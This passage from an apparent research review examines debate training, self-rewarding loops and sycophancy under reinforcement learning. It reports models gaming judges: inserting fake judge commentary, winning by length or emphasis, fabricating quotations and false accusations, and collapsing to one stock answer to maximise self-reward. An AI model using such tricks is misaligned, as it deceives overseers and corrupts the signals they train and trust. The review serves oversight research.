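The trained debaters were still not scrupulous. In the debate about the traveling family, a fully trained debater repeats the phrase "It's not big, but" dozens of times inside a quotation. In another, about a man preparing to propose to his girlfriend, a trained debater twice asserts in its opening speech that its opponent's quotation "is not found in the text", before it has seen any of the opponent's quotations. In its second speech, it makes the same charge about a genuine quotation, then gives the same sentence as the correct version.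 The judge can see from the program's marks that this charge is false.

Replies like these may explain why refutation contributed so little. The judge was as accurate after one turn as after two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected its decisions. The gain in accuracy seems to have come mainly from better evidence, although the original argument for debate depends on refutation.

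### Earlier attempts

Anthropic's fall 2023 progress update, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an earlier run on the same kind of question. The run used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2, each of which wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's. The judge was trained alongside them on the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% at step 0 to 74.7% at step 25 and 77.7% at step 50, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed near 67%.

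These averages pool debaters of every strength, so they show the effect of training the judge, even though they resemble the later result. More skillful debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the most likely reason was the limited ability of models at the time. Another possibility is that the debaters had no more evidence to offer, since the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

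Two studies from 2024 made debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, by using best-of-n sampling to pick the most convincing speeches. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did this on QuALITY and also had models revise their speeches after criticism. With the strongest debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' skill but fell as consultants became more persuasive.

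Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge in that study agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultancy accuracy was flat with their own calibrated judge, so a gullible judge may account for part of the earlier decline. The rise in debate accuracy is also weaker evidence about optimization than it may seem, because Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters built from four language models, and the choice of model predicted skill better than the amount of selection did. The selection was also mild, because keeping the best of 16 speeches corresponds to a KL distance of only about 1.8.

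*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. This effect was clearest in reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, and weaker in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Keeping the best of four speeches made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

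### Would more training help?

Arnesen and colleagues see signs that further optimization would make the judge more accurate. Accuracy has room to rise, since a judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The upward trend on hard questions and the transfer to GPT-4o also support this expectation.

It is unclear where further gains in accuracy would come from. Accuracy rose when debaters learned to quote more. In the Anthropic run, debaters became more skilled without learning to quote more, and accuracy did not rise. Khan and colleagues also found that their stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and that accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. This pattern is only a correlation across a few experiments, but if it holds, the gains should shrink once both sides are already quoting the decisive passages. After that,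 debate would have to improve accuracy through refutation, and this run gives little reason to expect that it would.

Quoting also matters so much because the debaters' only advantage was access to the story. The judge was probably the stronger model in every other respect, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text and used debaters more capable than the judges, without training them. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar scientific topics. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a related format with a single critic. The critic helped only when it was better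 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of accepting them.

The accuracy curve does not measure the debaters' own honesty. The researchers assigned each debater an answer and rewarded it for arguing well, so in every training debate one copy of the model earned reward for defending a false answer. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers acknowledged that so far the supervisor has become more accurate, while the aim is to make the trained model more truthful. The 2024 experiment found that the imitator would choose to defend the correct answer 66% of the time, but it does not report this figure for later checkpoints.

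Kenton and colleagues gave one debater something closer to a free choice by letting it defend the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often if an opponent was present than if the model argued alone. When it was right, judges were somewhat less accurate with an opponent present. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending what they appeared to believe, though they could write higher-quality arguments for the opposite side. Both results suggest that a debater free to choose would often do better by being honest, but neither result comes from training.

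Finally, a longer run would give the debaters more chances to find the fixed judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favor longer arguments, even weaker ones, so they limited the length of speeches. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic by reinforcement learning without such a limit, and the critic soon won almost every debate by writing more.

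## Debate compared with a lone model under a fixed judge

In the reading-comprehension experiment, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so training could not change what the model itself would answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. They trained one model alone against a fixed judge, and another with an opponent that criticized its answers. The lone model learned to fool the judge and became less accurate. The debate-trained model's accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there for the rest of the run.

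### Alice, Bob and the judge

The task is competition mathematics, with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trains on half the problems, and the other half are held out for validation. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never change. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, so for most of the run a weaker model judges a stronger one.

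One policy plays two roles. As Alice, it reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. As Bob, it reads the problem and Alice's visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample this verdict eight times. If a fraction r of the votes favor Alice, then

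Alice's reward = r, and Bob's reward = 1 − r.

If Alice gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Bob also loses reward in proportion to the number of words he writes over the limit, and both roles face a penalty for breaking the required format. The researchers use the known answers only to measure accuracy, not to calculate these rewards.

Bob therefore earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The default prompt told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that had no material flaw, but Bob earns nothing for doing this and convincing the judge. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Bob behaved the same way under a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against Alice.

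The baseline keeps Alice and the judge but leaves out Bob. The researchers also trained Alice with a reward from a program that compares the final answer with the known one. This shows roughly how well Alice could do if the reward contained no mistakes.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising on the validation problems, while accuracy peaked early and then declined. The judge was also getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

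MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN count the correct answers the judge accepts and the wrong ones it rejects, and FP and FN count the wrong answers it accepts and the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Plain judge accuracy would be misleading here. If 73% of Alice's answers were correct, a judge could reach about 73% accuracy by accepting nearly everything, but its coefficient would be close to zero. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

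| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6% | Declines |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 4 | 74.7% | Holds |
| Alice alone, rewarded for known answers | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The three baseline runs differ only in their random seed, whereas three of the four debate runs use different word limits and the fourth uses a different prompt. The researchers still pooled the debate runs because their curves looked alike. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

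Comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers needed the answer key to find the peaks. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, and would probably end up with a later, worse checkpoint. Debate's flat curve therefore matters more than the two extra points at the peak for the problems debate is meant to address.

In the baseline, Alice began to use obvious tricks, inserting commentary written as if by the judge or by Bob, who takes no part in the baseline. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

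One late solution concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, counts the subsets of the other seven letters, and answers 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. The solution also describes an imagined "easy win" in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge follows every step, and the actual judge accepted the solution.

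*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

Alice did not develop the same tricks under debate, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one solution from 65% of the way through a debate run, Alice finds the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation has three positive roots. Bob points out that the equation has only one real root at the claimed minimum, so the expression cannot reach that value, and the judge rules against Alice.

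The gap between training and validation reward was much larger when the reward came from known answers than when it came from the judge. A small gap usually suggests that a model has learned something general, which here may have been how to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge carry over from one problem to another more readily than mathematical skills do. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap for known answers grew far more than the gap for the lone model under the judge. If their explanation is right, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it everywhere.

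### Testing whether the debaters had stopped learning

The win rate between Alice and Bob can stay flat even if both are still learning. If Alice wins 60% of debates both halfway through training and at the end, both players may have stayed the same, or Alice may have learned to write clearer solutions while Bob learned to find subtler gaps in them.

To separate these cases, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which a checkpoint plays opponents from other points in the run. In the run with the 100-word limit, they paired each Alice with the Bobs from the same point, 5% of the run earlier and 5% of the run later. If Alice is still learning, later versions of Alice should win more often against the same Bob. If Bob is still learning, the same Alice should win less often against later versions of Bob.

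Alice improved for about the first 40% of the run, and Bob for roughly the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after that, which fits with validation accuracy leveling off around the 40% mark. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which honest debaters forget how to answer dishonest ones.

However, the test compares only checkpoints that are close together in training. A change too slow to show up over 5% of the run could still add up over the remaining 60%. Pairing the final Alice with much earlier Bobs would be a better test for forgotten skills. Cross-play also cannot distinguish better mathematics from better persuasion, because a win only means that the judge was convinced.

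### A lower peak avoided, or a later decline?

Debate also learned more slowly than the baseline. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, and the rest trained Bob.

If progress scaled with both quantities, a debate run would contain about one eighth as much solution training as a baseline run with the same number of steps. The estimate is crude because learning does not scale this simply and the two roles share their weights. Still, the end of a debate run might correspond to an early point in the baseline run, before most of the decline.

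The higher peak is some evidence against this explanation. Slowing the baseline should mostly stretch its curve in time without raising it, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. The plateau also lasted about one and a half times as long as the rise before it. But the ablations do not include the most direct control, a lone Alice trained at the lower rate for correspondingly longer. Kenton and colleagues also give training time only as a percentage of each run, so the plateau could have lasted hundreds of steps or thousands.

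Experiments with a weaker judge suggest that the exchange itself accounts for some of debate's advantage. This judge had no private reasoning and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The lone model fooled it faster. Debate held up better, and adding a rebuttal by Alice after Bob's critique brought accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate under the standard judge. The comparison is still confounded, because with three turns to train, only about a third of the updates go to Alice's first solution.

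The same experiment suggests that debate may slow the decline in the judge's reliability without stopping it. The standard judge lost some reliability even in ordinary debate, where its coefficient fell at about the same rate as the weaker judge's did with a rebuttal. The weaker judge's coefficient started lower.

Another variant delayed hacking but did not prevent it. The researchers prompted a lone Alice to give wrong answers to the weaker judge, and the model spent about 20% of the run learning to ignore the prompt. Its accuracy improved, and then it hacked the judge, more slowly than a model with the normal prompt.

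Debate's stability also depended on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit, where Bob won by writing more. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restricts the players. Even with a 150-word limit, Bob began using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. A more persuasive model might need a tighter limit, which would leave less room to explain a real error.

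### Does the critic need training?

Much of the case for debate depends on the critic improving along with the model it criticizes. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the two must be trained together.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in a 2026 study that used best-of-n selection instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, and many critiques of each solution. On coding, selecting the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference.

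The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of 20 solutions is mild optimization, and it cannot teach a model a trick that works across problems. A prompted critic could be good enough until the solver learns through training to get around it. The researchers offer a similar explanation and add that their sample was too small to detect a modest benefit.

*RLAC* (2025) followed this process over many rounds. A generator writes short biographies, and a critic picks one claim that is probably wrong. A separate checker then compares the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if the claim is false, and the generator earns 1 otherwise, so the critic cannot win by challenging a true claim.

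With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts first fell from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still bad at spotting errors, and then rose to 0.889. Accuracy kept rising as the KL distance from the starting model grew. Training against a fixed reward model also moved the generator away from its starting point, but the share of correct facts reached only 0.723. Plotting accuracy against KL distance would help show whether the DeepMind debaters were stable under optimization pressure or had moved less from their starting model.

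In a smaller version of the experiment, freezing the critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts than training it (0.825 against 0.817), partly because the generator wrote less. It produced 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Leaving out doubtful facts is not dishonest, so the trained critic's advantage here is more in usefulness than in honesty. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error dropped from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

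Updating the judge during training is another way to help it keep up with the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on mathematics against a learned reward model. When the reward model was fixed, test accuracy fell from about 58% to below 52% near step 120 as the reward approached its maximum. Accuracy held at about 58% when the reward model was updated throughout the run. But each update needs both a solution that a program has confirmed against a known answer and a corrupted copy of that solution. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a verifier together, also uses known answers in the generator's reward. Neither method would work unchanged on problems without known answers, but debate could still be used on them.

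Training an opponent doesn't guarantee a plateau either. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a generator of market data trains against a critic that learns to distinguish its output from real data. All three 50-step runs peaked between steps 15 and 20, at 16% to 22% better than the starting model. By step 50, one run was 25% worse than the starting model and the other two had lost nearly all their gains. The critic could again distinguish generated data from real data, yet the generator's reward kept rising. The task involves neither debate nor language, but it shows that stopping a run at step 20 can hide a decline that starts soon afterward.

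A flat curve may also mean that the models learned very little. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover–estimator debate on QuALITY. Over 100 to 120 iterations, the estimator's errors fluctuated without a clear trend, and the 1-billion-parameter prover's KL distance from its starting point barely changed.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Insufficient training seems a simpler explanation. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in 100 iterations, and the small models had trouble splitting a claim into related subclaims. Training changed the starting model so little that it never came near the debate equilibrium, so the experiment cannot show whether that equilibrium is stable.

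### Correct answers and honest answers

Alice's accuracy measures whether her final answer matches the key. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, even if its author knew about the gap and hid it. The judge's instructions make such reasoning harder to catch because they base the verdict only on the final answer. A judge who sees a real flaw in the reasoning must still work out whether the answer is wrong.

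In the experiment that comes closest to testing honesty, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to hide a subtle mistake that leads to a wrong answer. At first the model complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution includes the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the prompt and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a model with the ordinary prompt. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. This happened both with and without Bob, so it is stronger evidence about the reward than about debate. They call it a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than learned dishonesty.

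Bob did not improve in the same way. When the researchers also prompted Bob to mislead the weaker judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors and bluffed. Training did not correct this because the judge often accepted the false claims. Even with the normal prompt, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solutions when the judge was weak. Alice's accuracy still rose in these runs.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately accept some dishonesty from Bob. They compare his role to that of a highly motivated defense attorney and plan to keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. But Alice and Bob share weights, so the deployed model will have earned reward for false accusations throughout training. They did not measure whether this affects the model's honesty outside the debate.

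A final experiment tested how easily a model could persuade this judge of the truth. The researchers froze Alice and used the known answers to reward Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether for or against Alice. Bob improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's answers as right or wrong, Bob learned to do so reasonably well. Bob could therefore often tell whether an answer was right, but had trouble convincing the judge.

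## Models that reward themselves over several rounds

In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers, so the judge changes whenever the model does. If the model became a better judge as it became a better writer, it could in principle keep improving without new human labels. The earliest experiments ran for a few rounds and measured which answers GPT-4 preferred. In longer runs on mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy rose at first and then, in most cases, collapsed.

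### One model as author and judge

Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of a few thousand prompts.
2. The same model, or a separate reward model, scores the answers.
3. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, one preferred and one rejected.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

Researchers call this iterative or online DPO, because the pairs come from the current model instead of a fixed dataset.

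In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using scores it gave its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of 5. The rubric gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, so no point depended directly on whether the answer was true. The first of the three iterations was ordinary supervised training on human examples, and only the other two used the model's own scores.

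| | Supervised training only | One self-rewarded round | Two self-rewarded rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

GPT-4 decided which answers won, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's longer answers may have helped it win. The model's improvement in judging was measured against human rankings of answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own increasingly long answers.

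The last row is the experiment's closest measure of truthfulness across rounds, and its scores fall slightly while the win rate doubles. Yuan and colleagues expected some loss on tests unrelated to the training prompts, and a fall in recall doesn't show that a model has become less honest. They ran no safety evaluation and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints every 200 steps to decide when each round should stop.

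*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version that also trains the judge. The model acts as a meta-judge too, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer. These comparisons provide preference pairs for training it to judge. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge.

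Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters because the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. Without a correction like this, iterative DPO tends to produce long answers with too much information, as *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also found.

Even so, the judge's scores drifted upward. The researchers had it score answers from the original, untrained model at different points in the loop, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The meta-judge contributed to this by favoring the judgment that gave the higher score, 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it increasingly picked the first. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds, and they say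 these biases limited further improvement.

Neither experiment measured honesty. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged a model's answer to be better, so a confident falsehood can count as a win if GPT-4 doesn't detect it.

### When agreement is the reward

Mathematics problems let researchers check a model's self-assigned reward against the correct answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the written judgments with a vote. The model solves each problem 32 times, and its most common final answer is the label. Solutions that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. After each update, the new model votes on the next batch, so the judge changes at every step.

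Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. In eight attempts, the model answers 15 four times, 12 three times and 9 once. The vote makes 15 the label, and the average reward is 0.5. The update uses each solution's reward minus this average, so the four wrong solutions ending in 15 get +0.5 and the three correct solutions get −0.5. Training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, which gives 15 a larger share of the next vote.

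He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far one such label can push the model. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer, and let β again set the strength of the KL penalty, measured here from the current policy. If training continued on that label until it reached the best trade-off, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

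This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β at about 0.91, the odds triple each time. If the eight attempts reflect the model's true probabilities, repeated updates give:

| Updates | Says 15 (also the average reward) | Says 12 (correct) | Says 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

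A real training step moves only part of this distance. But if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, as He and colleagues proved. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true, so if 12 had won the first vote, the same updates would have made the model almost always right.

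The method therefore works while the majority is usually right and becomes less reliable on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that were wrong rose sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems where nearly all its majority answers were wrong, agreement among its answers approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

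Other rewards that a model can compute for itself have the same weakness. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, defines the reward for an answer as the log-probability the model assigns to it, so the answers the model was already most likely to write get the highest rewards.

### How accuracy rises and then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by voting and tested it on separate competition problems. Its accuracy roughly doubled, and early in training it improved about as fast as a model rewarded for matching known answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on known answers continued to improve.

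The self-assigned reward and the KL distance from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because the reward is based on agreement among the model's own answers, a model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward without solving anything.

The eight-sample example makes it hard to see why accuracy first rises for so long. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that a wrong label has little effect on its own problem because every problem in a batch changes the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of one run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update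 would make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

The errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which penalized the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Giving one stock answer to every problem looks like an extreme case of a shared error, which may be why the collapse comes suddenly once the model does this often. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned only in the starting model and at steps 10 and 20, so their measurements don't show what happens hundreds of steps later.

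*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives more direct evidence that collapse spreads between problems. Removing one direction of change common to the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a full network, however, another shared instability took its place and accuracy still fell.

The pattern extends beyond one model and one reward. He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence, and tuned the settings of each. All five rose and then fell. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, while rewarding certainty about each next word produced repetition. Majority voting declined more gradually, but even with its most stable settings it collapsed at around 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports one exception, a small model specialized in mathematics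 that remained stable under majority voting. That model also collapsed, after about 200 steps, when the reward was its own certainty.

The timing of the collapse varies widely between models. He and colleagues trained seven models with settings chosen to speed it up, and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of each model's self-assigned rewards matched the true ones. The first model reached that point at step 14 and the last at step 195. A 100-step run would have shown the collapse in only some of these models.

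A collapse in accuracy may also leave much of a model's knowledge in place. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored similarly on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after a majority-vote collapse. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end while their reasoning stayed largely intact. If so, the models gave answers that their own reasoning did not support, which is closer to dishonesty than forgetting would be. The comparison did not test what the collapsed models believed.

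### What delays the collapse

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small sample was enough. The evidence is good for this model and dataset, but the remedy needs some known answers. A sudden rise in reward or KL distance could serve as a warning when no answers are known, but in these runs it came only as accuracy was already falling.

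Another option is to keep the labels fixed. When the starting model voted once on every problem and training used those stored labels throughout, the run was much more stable and about as accurate as ordinary self-training at its best. The model could no longer get a wrong answer marked correct by repeating it. But any mistakes in the stored labels remain, and the labels don't improve as the model does.

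Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most, a choice that requires no known answers. They saw no reward hacking in three passes through this data, and accuracy roughly matched that of training on the full set with known answers. This result is among the more promising, but it comes from a single model and leaves out the hard problems, for which self-supervision would be most useful.

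He and colleagues found that the model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved its accuracy on other tests. Part of the explanation for the stability is that the model changed little. Its KL distance from the starting point was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A small training set may therefore prevent collapse by limiting how much the model learns.

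A model can judge its own work more safely when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then check whether their own expressions did so. The checker's accuracy dipped at around step 200 as the policy began to exploit it, then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. This is encouraging for arithmetic, but many questions on which a model might mislead people are harder to check.

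### Renewing the reward model with outside labels

Majority voting becomes unstable even though it updates its labels at every step, so updating the judge is not enough to keep training stable. Updates help more when the new labels come from outside the policy. For example, iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) retrains the reward model each round on people's choices between new answers, much as prover–verifier games retrain the verifier.

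*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared new answers from the latest policy, and a much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the smaller model for 6,000 PPO steps. The experiment could track both the reward the policy was trained on and the gold score it was meant to improve.

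In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from its original weights each round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Part of that advantage probably came from more data, since the alternatives used only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped less, though it became more competitive with larger models.

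Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Most methods were run with eight random seeds, so this is fairly strong evidence that updating the reward model delays overoptimization in small systems. But the gold score stands for human approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more truthful.

Updating the judge did not reliably fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the old and new weights worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting the policy each round was the most robust approach, but each policy then trained for only one round, like Kirchner and colleagues'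 provers.

### Traits that build up across rounds

Continuing to train the same weights can also strengthen a model's habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. In their DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

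When the weights carried over between cycles, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone grew stronger each time. In some runs these traits became extreme and sentences got shorter, but the answers still read as mostly coherent. Restarting from the original model each cycle largely prevented this growth. Supervised training on the model's own outputs usually left traits unchanged or weakened them.

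The same process could amplify sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports on 15 models trained with DPO on preferred and rejected answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became. A loop that pairs a slightly flattering new model with a less flattering old one might therefore teach more flattery each round, even if nobody selects for it.

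Roe and colleagues did not test this, because they studied sycophancy only under supervised training. Sycophancy grew over the cycles in one case, but it grew again in only five of ten repeats with new random seeds. It grew in none of the repeats in which they also retrained the model that first received the trait.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tracks sycophancy within runs, through 1,000 steps of GRPO. In each of 40 runs, the reward emphasized or suppressed a particular value, such as mentorship, and sycophancy in the two groups diverged as training went on. By the end, 19 of the 20 models trained to emphasize a value were more sycophantic than the neutral baseline, and all 20 trained to suppress one were less sycophantic. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, so the evidence is the overall pattern.

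A model's confidence can drift too. This matters for honesty because a model that sounds too sure misleads people even when it reports what it believes. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tracked a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, over five rounds of training on its own outputs. The model kept most of its knowledge and could still largely tell its better answers from its worse ones, but its confidence shifted. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme, corrected much of the error in confidence without labeled answers.

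That drift may have little to do with self-training itself. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 0.247 at the original temperature, and the same adjustment reduced it to 0.057.

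## Sycophancy and persuasion under training on human approval

Evidence is mixed on whether more training on human approval makes a model less honest. We might expect it to, because when people's choices supply the reward, a model can get more reward by agreeing with them or sounding convincing, whether or not its answer is true. In practice, some kinds of sycophancy rise, others fall, and the same model can appear to become more or less sycophantic depending on the test. Few studies track these changes within a single training run. Most compare a model before and after training, or compare checkpoints from the end of each training stage, which differ in data and method as well as in the amount of training.

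### Claude 2 during reinforcement learning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy throughout the reinforcement learning that produced Anthropic's Claude 2. The reward model had learned helpfulness from human choices and harmlessness from AI judgments. They used three measures:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive the model's comments on an argument are when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
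- Answer sycophancy is how much the model's accuracy changes when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
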